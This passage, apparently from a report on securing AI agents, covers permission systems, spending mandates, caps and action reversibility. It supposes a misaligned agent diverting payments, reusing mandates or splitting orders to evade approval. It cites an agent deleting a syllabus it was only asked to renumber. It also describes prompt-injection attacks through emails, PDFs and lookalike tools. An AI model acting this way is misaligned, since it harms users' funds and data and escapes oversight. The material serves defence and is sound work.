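Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow the agent to send a chat message only if the recipient is Alice, and any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The model's proposals do not take effect automatically. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules would refuse. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect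 at once only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any change other than a reduction in access counts as an expansion and needs approval. Planted text may lead the model to propose broader access, but it cannot make the solver classify that proposal as a reduction.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues capabilities much closer to Hardy's. For each tool call, the agent must obtain a signed token, which a gateway checks before passing the call to the tool. In the paper's sample banking policy, a payment token is valid for one payment within 30 seconds, and the agent can get it only after obtaining a token to check the balance. A trusted source, such as the user's request, must also support the recipient, so the agent can't get a token to pay an account number that appears only in an incoming document.

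One agent can pass a token to another, but the new token cannot last longer or have a larger budget than the original. Each transfer also reduces the number of further transfers allowed, so every chain of transfers ends. The action and the resource stay the same, so a supervising agent cannot turn a token for editing the supplier table into a read-only one, which full attenuation would allow.

AgentCap also withdraws authority from agents that behave suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 by default. A refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8. One refusal would therefore lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone again. This slows an agent probing for weaknesses, but an outsider could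 also hold up a company's payments by provoking a single refusal.

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 banking, travel, chat and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| System | Model running the agent | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
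| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% |

These figures do not show that Progent is safer than AgentCap. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both on the same 949 attacks with GPT-4o, both let through about the same number. That run included two attack tasks that Progent's published software leaves out, so Progent's rate seems to depend a good deal on the test.

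Progent's 1.0% came from a deliberately lax setting that approved every expansion of permissions. Without updates to the initial rules, the rate was 2.5%, so updates improved security even in the lax setting, probably because most of them removed permissions. Rules about arguments also helped. A simpler defence that removed whole tools stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work, because it had to allow or forbid every use of a tool.

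On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues reduced the rate to zero with rules written by hand, which suggests that the failures came from the model's choice of rules, not their enforcement.

AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o had a similar cause. Some attacks only changed what the agent wrote in its answer, which a check on tools cannot stop. The others used a tool argument that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that was not marked as untrusted. AgentCap has not yet been tested against attackers who adapt to it, and each test was run only once.

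*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which controls where each part of an agent's request may come from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the results in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the numbers in the report, but only the user may supply the name of the repository. Hidden text in a PDF could suggest another repository, and a rule that only listed forbidden websites might let the agent report there. IntentCap refuses because the user's request does not name that repository.

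The system divides its inputs into the user's request, instructions for the workflow, descriptions of tools, and whatever the agent finds while working. A language model assembles a short-lived grant from these inputs, and fixed software checks that each part of the grant came from the right source. The grant to report the results expires after one use.

In a replay of 3,746 security-related events from four benchmarks, IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions. When Zheng and colleagues treated all inputs as equally trustworthy, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). This is good evidence that tracking the sources of inputs matters, but weaker evidence that IntentCap would protect a working agent, because the researchers have not yet measured end-to-end attack success or tested attackers who adapt to the system.

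### Writing a policy from a sentence

The software in these systems enforces a policy exactly, but someone has to decide what the policy should be. The manager's request for bearings makes this unusually easy because it specifies a quantity, a price limit and a way to choose the supplier. A request like "Sort out the bearings before Friday" is closer to how people talk to assistants, and it specifies none of these.

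Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand. For each area of work, they listed every tool, the purposes it could serve and the arguments that needed protection, and they did not change the policy during the tests. A company could do the same for a purchasing agent with a dozen tools, but mistakes are easy to make. In a sample customer-service policy, their checking software found a permission to delete customers that no agent could use, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another rule forbade. People tend to discover a mistake that blocks an action when they need that action, but an unprotected argument may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

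Progent has a model write the rules, which saves this labour and produces a policy for each task. The model bases the first version only on the user's request, so text planted in an email cannot affect it. Writing the policy is harder when the request refers to something the model has not read.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. The list calls for summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's chat account, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would need a further tool. Both requests for access originate in emails. The solver can establish that each one expands the policy, but not which one the user would want.

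Whoever approves expansions must make that judgement. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. A busy manager might review expansions less carefully than a participant in a security test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request or a mistaken approval can leave the agent with more access than it needs.

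IntentCap avoids some of this by relying on explicit choices. The user selects files, names destinations and grants approvals, and the model can only narrow what those choices allow. If a user pastes a document into the request, the prototype does not let the pasted text supply a destination or an approval. This makes the user's intentions much clearer, but it requires the user to state them. A manager who has to select the supplier, the account and the quantity has done much of the purchasing agent's work.

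Translating the request into formal logic doesn't remove the problem either. Nikolaou and colleagues have a model turn plain-language requirements into formulas, and ordinary software then rejects any formula that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist, but a formula that passes these checks can still express something the user did not mean.

It is probably most practical to write the policy in two layers. Progent lets a company set permanent rules that no task-specific policy can override. The manufacturer could forbid every agent to edit bank details and let a model decide which inbox an agent may search for a particular order. If the model writes a careless policy, the agent can still do only what the permanent rules allow, so the company can work out its worst loss from those rules alone.

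### When agents give instructions to other agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. A coordinating agent might ask one specialist to read a database and another to send messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not make the whole group safe.

CaMeL treats the request an agent receives as trusted, because a user normally writes it. In a group of agents, the request may come from another agent and include text which that agent obtained from an untrusted source. The sending agent correctly handles the text as data, but the receiving agent gets it as part of its instructions, with no record of its origin, and its planner can act on it. An outsider can therefore change what the group does even though every agent follows its own rules.

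Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general to groups of agents in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists. If at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents can use the result of one call in another, there is always some user request for which outside text can alter an agent's plan. The proof shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't imply that they will often succeed.

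The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Tool output must instead be passed as a sealed variable that keeps its tags. The receiving planner can use the variable by name without seeing its contents.

The test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate protection exploited the loss of information about where data came from when it passed between agents.

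The averages hide large differences between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result may be due more to the benchmark's fixed attacks than to the model's resistance, since more adaptive attackers in a large public competition found weaknesses in every leading model tested. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests more on its design than on the drop from 0.2% to zero, which involved only a handful of attacks.

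CaMeL's security policies were also switched off during the tests, so the tests measured whether outsiders could change an agent's plan but not whether the system would stop bad data from entering a legitimate payment. The proof and the remedy apply to groups of agents with a clear chain of command. Agents that talk freely among themselves or share a memory may have no clear point at which to separate instructions from data.

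### A planner with the wrong goals

CaMeL mainly protects against outsiders. It keeps their text away from the planner because it relies on the planner to do what the user asked. In the tagging scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, any value the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted. A misaligned planner could therefore divert money by writing in an account number of its own choice, which would be tagged as trusted. A policy that checked only the tags would allow the payment, while one that compared the number with the company's supplier table would block it.

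AgentCap and IntentCap make fewer assumptions about the model. AgentCap refuses a protected argument that has no support in trusted material, even if the model invented it without prompting from an attacker. IntentCap treats both the model that plans and the model that assembles the grants as untrusted. If the policy protected the account number, either system would make it difficult for a misaligned purchasing agent to pay an account that did not come from the manager or the company's records.

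How well Progent protects against a misaligned model depends on who checks the rules. A hijacked model cannot expand them without approval, but a misaligned model could write them too broadly at the start, and in the automatic settings nobody reviews that first version. Having a different model write the rules would help only if it did not share the first model's bad goals. The company's permanent rules are a better safeguard because the model has no part in writing them.

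None of these systems controls how an agent chooses among permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the access a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to favour one seller's product among several valid options. A misaligned agent could make the same choice without any persuasion.

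## Caps on spending and other resources

A spending cap works best alongside limits on how often an agent can pay, whom it can pay and for how long.

### How a cap works

The manufacturer might set five limits on its agent. A per-action cap allows no order above $2,500, a cumulative cap allows $5,000 a month, and a rate limit allows one order a day. A list of allowed counterparties names the suppliers the agent may pay. An expiry date ends the agent's authority to buy after three months unless someone renews it.

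With only the per-order cap and the rate limit, the agent could spend $55,000 in a month of 22 working days. The cumulative cap reduces that to $5,000. With only the cumulative cap, the agent could spend the whole $5,000 on one bad order. The other two limits spread the spending over at least two days, which gives someone a chance to notice after the first $2,500. The list of suppliers makes it harder for an outsider to receive the money, and the expiry date removes forgotten permissions.

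To enforce the cumulative cap, software has to check each order before sending it. If S is the amount already spent, R the amount committed to orders still in progress, x the new order and C the cap, the software allows the order only when

S + R + x ≤ C.

Money reserved for pending orders is easy to forget when checking a spending cap. Suppose two agents share a $5,000 budget and have spent $3,000, and each submits a $2,000 order at the same moment. If the software checks each order only against the amount already spent, it will approve both and the total will reach $7,000. The software has to reserve money for the first order before it checks the second.

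If the spending total resets at the start of each month, the agent can place a $2,500 order on each of the last two working days of January and the first two of February, spending $10,000 in four working days. Counting spending over the most recent 30 days instead would prevent this.

### A purchase under AP2

The manufacturer can put these checks in its own ordering system, but a shopper who sends an agent to an online shop doesn't control the shop's software. The shop and the payment company therefore need proof of what the shopper allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides that proof through spending mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

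AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers the money. Each begins as an open mandate, which states conditions, and ends as a closed mandate, which authorises one specific purchase. The documentation for version 0.2 includes a sample order for limited-edition gold sneakers, which an agent buys while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They allow one pair of the sneakers, from one named shop, for at most $200, within one hour.
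2. An approval screen shows these terms to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen must run on ordinary software, not a language model. It signs the mandates and includes a code that ties them to this agent's digital key, so another program can't use them. The user then leaves.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and fills a cart. The shop signs a record of the item, the price and the terms of sale.
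4. The agent closes both mandates by adding a digital fingerprint of the shop's record, and signs them with its key. If anyone changed the record, the fingerprint would no longer match.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the purchase meets every condition, the provider issues a payment token.
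6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the cart against them and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase, and the shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

Different companies enforce different conditions:

| Condition in the open mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Items and quantities | Shop |
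| Shops where the agent may buy | Shop |
| Minimum and maximum for one payment | Credential provider and, where involved, card network |
| Total budget, number of payments and time between them | Credential provider and, where involved, card network |
| Who may receive the money, and from which card or account | Credential provider and, where involved, card network |
| Dates on which payment may happen | Credential provider and, where involved, card network |

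All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses an AI agent to talk to customers. A condition the checking software doesn't recognise counts as a failure. The shop can then return an error called "unresolved constraint" and bring the user back to approve the exact purchase. It can also bring the user back when it isn't sure it can supply what the user wants, for instance because the mandate doesn't name a specific product.

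AP2 is weaker at stopping an agent from using one mandate twice. An agent could take the sneaker mandate to two checkouts at the same shop and spend $398. The protocol forbids this, but a misaligned agent might ignore the rule, so the $200 limit is firm only if something outside the agent checks for reuse. AP2 suggests that ordinary code should protect the agent's key and refuse to sign a second purchase. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject the duplicate, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

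The protocol also lets one company fill several or all of these roles. A company that supplies the agent, the approval screen and the wallet could still run the checks properly, but a flaw in its systems might defeat several checks at once.

### Card tokens and computing budgets

A company can limit payments without mandates. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes tokens from the payment company Stripe that let an agent pay with a method the user has already approved, without seeing the card details. Visa and Mastercard are testing similar arrangements in which an agent shops within preset limits and the card network can distinguish it from a malicious bot. Some digital-currency wallets can also limit how much an agent spends and how often it pays, and allow payments only to listed recipients.

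A token protects the card number and fits into existing card networks, but it doesn't necessarily describe the goods. A token that allowed $2,500 to one supplier could still be used to pay for the wrong size of bearing. AP2's checkout mandate can specify the size, but the shop has to check it.

Running an agent also costs money, because the operator pays for the text the model reads and writes on each call. An agent that keeps retrying a failed search may make hundreds of calls. A monthly limit on the account can act too late, because a runaway task may finish before the system adds up the bill. Microsoft built TokenOps to enforce a budget for each task while the agent is still working on it.

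In an early test, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent under a shared $2 limit. Each agent counted only its own spending, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check. The engineers moved the count into one shared ledger. TokenOps can now also calculate the next call's maximum cost and, if that would exceed the budget, shorten the permitted answer or stop the task.

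A strict check of the ledger before every call adds a delay when the agents run in separate processes, so by default TokenOps checks a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. As a result, agents working at the same time could briefly exceed the shared limit.

When a task has used about 80% of its budget, the system switches to a cheaper model or shortens the input. It stops the task only as a last resort, since stopping useful work also does harm. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per task, and the share of tasks that finished within the limit rose from 67% to 96%. The sample is small, and the engineers acknowledge that a cost cap can't show whether an answer is right, so tasks that finished within the limit may still have been done incorrectly.

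### What happened at Knight Capital

Stockbrokers have dealt with fast, automated spending for much longer. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is unreasonable, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review all its controls at least once a year.

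Knight Capital, a large US broker, was subject to the rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to an update that a technician had not copied to one of eight servers. The update reused a switch that had once activated a program called Power Peg, so new orders started Power Peg on the server that lacked the update.

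Power Peg broke large orders into small ones. It had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function without retesting the program. As a result, the server now sent small orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the software sending the small orders.

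In the roughly 45 minutes that the fault lasted, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million cap on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the cap wasn't connected to software that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but it didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's limits for some trading groups also left out orders still in progress, the R in the earlier formula. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

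Knight's loss involved no AI agent and did not depend on anyone there having bad goals. A working cap of a few million dollars would have prevented most of the loss, even if nobody understood the fault. But a regulation already required such a cap, and the loss still happened, so a company that deploys agents should test whether its cap blocks orders that exceed it, not just check that a limit has been set.

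The rule does not specify the size of the cap. SEC staff left the amount to each firm's "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq, a legal news site. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists common mistakes by firms, including setting limits that were unreasonable for their business, lacking procedures to restore limits after a temporary increase, and relying on separate controls without considering their combined effect.

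### What a cap misses

Slightly overpriced orders can stay within a cap and still add up. Suppose bearings normally cost $48 a box and the manager allows up to $60. If the agent buys 40 boxes at $60 twice a month, it spends $4,800, which is within the $5,000 cap but wastes $960 a month, or $11,520 a year. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) found that planted text could influence purchases by agents using an earlier version of AP2. The protocol's designers accept that an agent may choose badly and rely on the mandate to limit how much the choice can cost.

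An agent can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting an order. If the manufacturer requires approval for any order above $2,500, an agent that wants to spend $4,800 can place two orders of $2,400 on successive days. The monthly cap limits how much the agent can spend this way, but the manager never reviews the purchase. The manufacturer could add up orders over a short period, as the market access rule does for brokers. For example, it could require approval when orders to one supplier exceed $2,500 in a week.

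The same problem can go unnoticed with mandates because an AP2 budget covers only one mandate. If the manager signs three mandates, each with a budget of $2,000, the agent can spend $6,000. The company also needs a cap on the account that funds all three, as it does when many agents have separate caps.

The manager may also sign the wrong mandate. Under AP2, the agent drafts the terms, so a misaligned or mistaken agent could propose a higher limit or a vaguer description than the manager intended. The approval screen displays the terms accurately, but the manager still has to notice the error. If the manager wanted 500 bearings but signs a mandate for 500 boxes of them, the mandate is still valid.

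A spending limit could be wrong by a factor of 100 if the software that writes a mandate and the software that checks it don't both use cents or both use dollars. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment in cents, and the sneaker mandate records $200 as 20000, but another example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars.

Users can also make a mandate too strict by mistake. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a meeting in June, describes a shopper who sets a limit of £200 when the right product costs £202. The shopper might gladly pay the £2, but a shop that let the agent exceed the limit would make the limit meaningless. Participants worried that many consumers would not understand their mandates, especially if they agreed to them in open-ended conversation. Standard, pre-written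 mandates would be clearer but would restrict what the agent could do.

### Who uses these payments and who pays for mistakes

By mid-2026, agent payments had few steady customers, although Clifford Chance counted four major standards that had appeared within a year. One of them, x402, which lets software pay for online services, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volumes had since fallen sharply. The early figures may have reflected incentives more than ordinary demand. OpenAI had withdrawn a pilot that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. AP2 and x402 still had limited adoption, while closed systems run by single companies were doing better commercially.

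Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and a related system for proving a user's consent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. Nishant Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer, argues that common standards would stop companies from describing consent in incompatible ways. *Agent Payments Protocol*, on the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, reported in June 2026 that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

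The law on payments by AI agents is less settled than the technology. Davidovic and Tourpe note that most payment systems require a payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. Software generally doesn't qualify as such an agent, and the account holder may never have seen the individual purchase. Participants at the June meeting said there was no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

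Participants nevertheless thought liability would be fairly clear when a consumer had signed a precise mandate, and that businesses could settle much of it by contract. A mandate makes it easier to establish whether an agent exceeded its instructions. It helps less when the agent follows its instructions but spends an unreasonable amount, and participants expected early lawsuits to include such cases. The UK Treasury had signalled that new payment rules would cover agents, but businesses were still waiting for the rules.

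AP2's signed records can serve as evidence, but the protocol leaves others to handle disputes. *AP2 Mandates*, the guide to using AP2 with the related shopping standard UCP, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business". If the purchasing agent buys overpriced bearings within its mandate, the supplier can produce a signed record that the manufacturer allowed the purchase. The mandate limits the manufacturer's losses but may also make them harder to recover.

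## Classifying and budgeting irreversible actions

A spending cap treats reversible and irreversible purchases alike. If the purchasing agent spends $2,000 on standard bearings, the supplier may take them back for a small fee, but if it spends $2,000 on bearings cut to an unusual size, the money is probably gone. A spending cap also doesn't prevent actions that cost almost nothing but destroy something valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) describes a Claude agent that was asked only to renumber pages but deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

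A company can instead sort actions by how far it could undo them, and limit the total harm that it could not undo.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides agents' actions into four kinds. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. Booking a ticket can't be undone exactly, but the traveller can cancel it for a fee, just as the sender of a mistaken email can send a correction. Engineers call this compensation, a term from 1980s database research, and it leads to an acceptable situation that still differs from the original. Actions of the fourth kind, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, can be neither undone nor compensated for.

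A more skilled agent faces the same constraint because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, better planning cannot unsend an email. Changing course becomes easier only if someone changes the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function to a booking service, or rearranges the work so that the irreversible steps come last.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have a full record of that state, whoever wants to restore it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. As long as the purchasing agent can write to the stock table, it can use last night's backup to correct a wrong count. But if a supplier has already read the wrong count on a shared portal and dispatched a lorry, correcting the count will not undo the dispatch.

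Disclosure never meets the last condition. Even if a competitor destroys its copy of the manufacturer's price list, its staff have still seen the prices. A backup doesn't help, because it only protects against losing information. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately sending any content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message. When a notice is incidental, such as the automatic email that follows a calendar change, they classify the action by the change itself. They acknowledge that the boundary between deliberate and incidental delivery needs clearer guidance.

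### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples here apply their criteria to the purchasing agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Look up a stock count | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Edit a private stock file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
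| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Order bearings that the supplier will take back for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, or an unpredictable amount of effort | Change who can log in to the supplier database | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Email a confidential price list to a competitor | Never act alone |

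Ordinary software assigns the class before the agent acts. It looks up the tool in a registry, which records the class of the tool's broadest effect, and then checks whether the particular request fits a narrower, safer form. For instance, a database tool that can run any command starts in a high class, but a simple query that only reads a table can receive a lower one. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless trusted information about it supports a lower class. A company can also lower some private changes to R1 by saving the earlier state, as long as the software confirms the save before the action goes ahead. Saving the earlier state cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

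The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of the tools (62.1%) in R0, 115 (21.5%) in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes in between. Of the tools that change anything, more than half are irreversible in their broadest use. These figures count available tools, and agents may rarely use the dangerous ones.

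The labels are the researchers' draft judgements, made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggested ratings in batches, and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry. Agreement was good at the extremes, with 28 of 34 for R0 and 30 of 34 for R4, but Sufi confirmed one of the 31 tools labelled R1 and rated the other 30 as harder to reverse. The disagreement over R1 matters because it is the highest class in which an agent may change something without asking.

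Most companies will not have a registry and will rely on what tools declare about themselves. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) describes four optional yes-or-no hints that a tool can carry: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. An agent's software must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files.

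Even accurate hints omit the cost of compensation, so they cannot identify an R2 action. Waghmare and Sufi compared hints with registry labels for 481 tools and found different classes for 118. If an agent had to ask before any action in R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. The registry is still a draft, so some of the differences may be errors in its labels.

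### The guard that watches a whole session

A tool's risk also depends on what the agent has already done. Fetching a web page is harmless if the agent has read nothing confidential, but an agent that has read the supplier table could leak it by writing the data into the web address it requests. The Model Context Protocol blog uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

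Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard for this case. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out moves to R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs and achieved their goal in 47. The researchers could identify the action that caused the harm in 29 of those 47.

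The guard would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simple read/write rule, which requires approval for every change but not for reads, would have paused 18, and a rule that requires approval only for the most severe actions would have paused nine. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard made only nine more approval requests than the read/write rule.

The guard's whole advantage over the read/write rule comes from treating web visits as suspicious. All 11 additional cases involved an agent visiting a web page, and when Waghmare and Sufi counted those visits as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18, the same number as the read/write rule. So the replay is good evidence for treating a web request as a possible leak, but much weaker evidence that five classes catch more attacks than two. Because the runs were recordings, the replay also could not show how many attacks a person would have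 refused.

### When undoing a mistake erases someone else's work

An action that is safe to undo at first can become harmful to undo later. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the file removed the agent's change but also erased the colleague's work. The same thing happened when the colleague edited the same line as the agent.

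Two other procedures avoided the loss. One restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Otherwise it did nothing, and the agent's mistake stayed in the file. The other merged the versions. If the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. If both had changed the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

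Similar problems appeared in other systems. Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their files, has a command that steps back one version. When a colleague had added a version after the agent's, this command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed that row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

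A company that checks only whether the original state has returned would count that last test as a success, so it also needs to check that later work has survived. It needs to know when an undo works, too, because the conditions can be narrow. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved plain text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in their version of Safari, so any single label for "close tab" would be wrong for some users.

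The tests ran one edit after another on small, artificial files. In real companies, several people and agents work at once, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback in this setting as an open problem, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with all the others. Many agents lack even the records needed to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to reverse decisions and their side effects was the rarest of the abilities it examined, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) at least shows the user, before a rollback, which completed steps it cannot compensate for.

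### Reversing an action within a cost limit

Software can also check whether an action can be undone before letting an agent take it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the software a handwritten list of ways to reverse each tool's effects. The software builds a sequence of undo steps for the proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and gives the sequence its lowest step score. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. For example, if the only way to undo a booking forfeits 30% of its value, that step has a loss weight of 0.3 and scores at most 0.7, so the agent cannot make the booking.

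On τ²-bench, this check improved the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, mainly for weaker models handling airline bookings. The scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the check prevented. The undo sequence is a prediction based on the list, and Kang and colleagues do not treat it as proof that recovery would work.

A score of 0.7 does not tell a company how much recovery might cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, from the bank JPMorgan Chase, measure this directly. They start from the fact that an action can have several outcomes. An order might ship at once or wait in a warehouse, for example. For a given recovery plan, they calculate two costs over all the outcomes s′:

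weak cost = max over s′ of the cheapest successful way back

strong cost = max over s′ of the most expensive way back.

An action is reversible within a budget k if some plan keeps the relevant cost at or below k. A weak cost within the budget means only that recovery could stay within k, while a strong cost within it guarantees that recovery will.

Their example is a shopping agent whose goal is to get back to having an item in its cart. Most steps cost 1, and returning a delivered item costs 10. If the agent adds an item to the cart, it can always get back to where it started at a cost of 1. If it places an order that has not shipped, it can cancel, search for the item and add it again, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, it must return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. The weak cost of placing an order is therefore 12.

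The strong cost has no upper limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it back to the cart, and the agent then has to search and try again. It will succeed eventually if the item keeps coming back into stock, but the number of attempts can't be known in advance. A company with a recovery budget of 15 might approve the order based on the weak cost and still spend 50 recovering.

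Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. They found a possible way to undo 900 of them, showed that 158 were irreversible, and could not classify the other 813. They could guarantee a maximum cost for undoing 383 of the 900. For another 506, all but two of them from a single problem, they found only plans that would eventually succeed, with no limit on the worst-case cost. The planning problems come with a list of every action and all its possible outcomes. A manufacturer has no such list for its suppliers, so it could guarantee a maximum cost for fewer of its agent's actions.

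### Relative reachability

The idea of charging an agent for irreversible effects is older than agents built on language models. It arose in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the reward is only for crossing a room quickly, the program may walk through a vase. A designer could forbid every irreversible action, but then a program that had to make an omelette could not break any eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

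total reward = r − βd.

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures the side effects, and β sets their weight. With a suitable β, breaking the eggs is worth the penalty but breaking the vase is not.

The difficulty is defining d. A simple choice is to charge the maximum penalty whenever the program can no longer return to an earlier state, but then breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead counts how many options the program has closed off. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the program can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If the program is now in state s and would have been in state s′ had it behaved differently, then

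d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states y. In one test, a program has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner puts every arrangement with the box elsewhere permanently out of reach. Pushing it sideways closes off fewer arrangements, so the program pays less and learns to take the slightly longer route.

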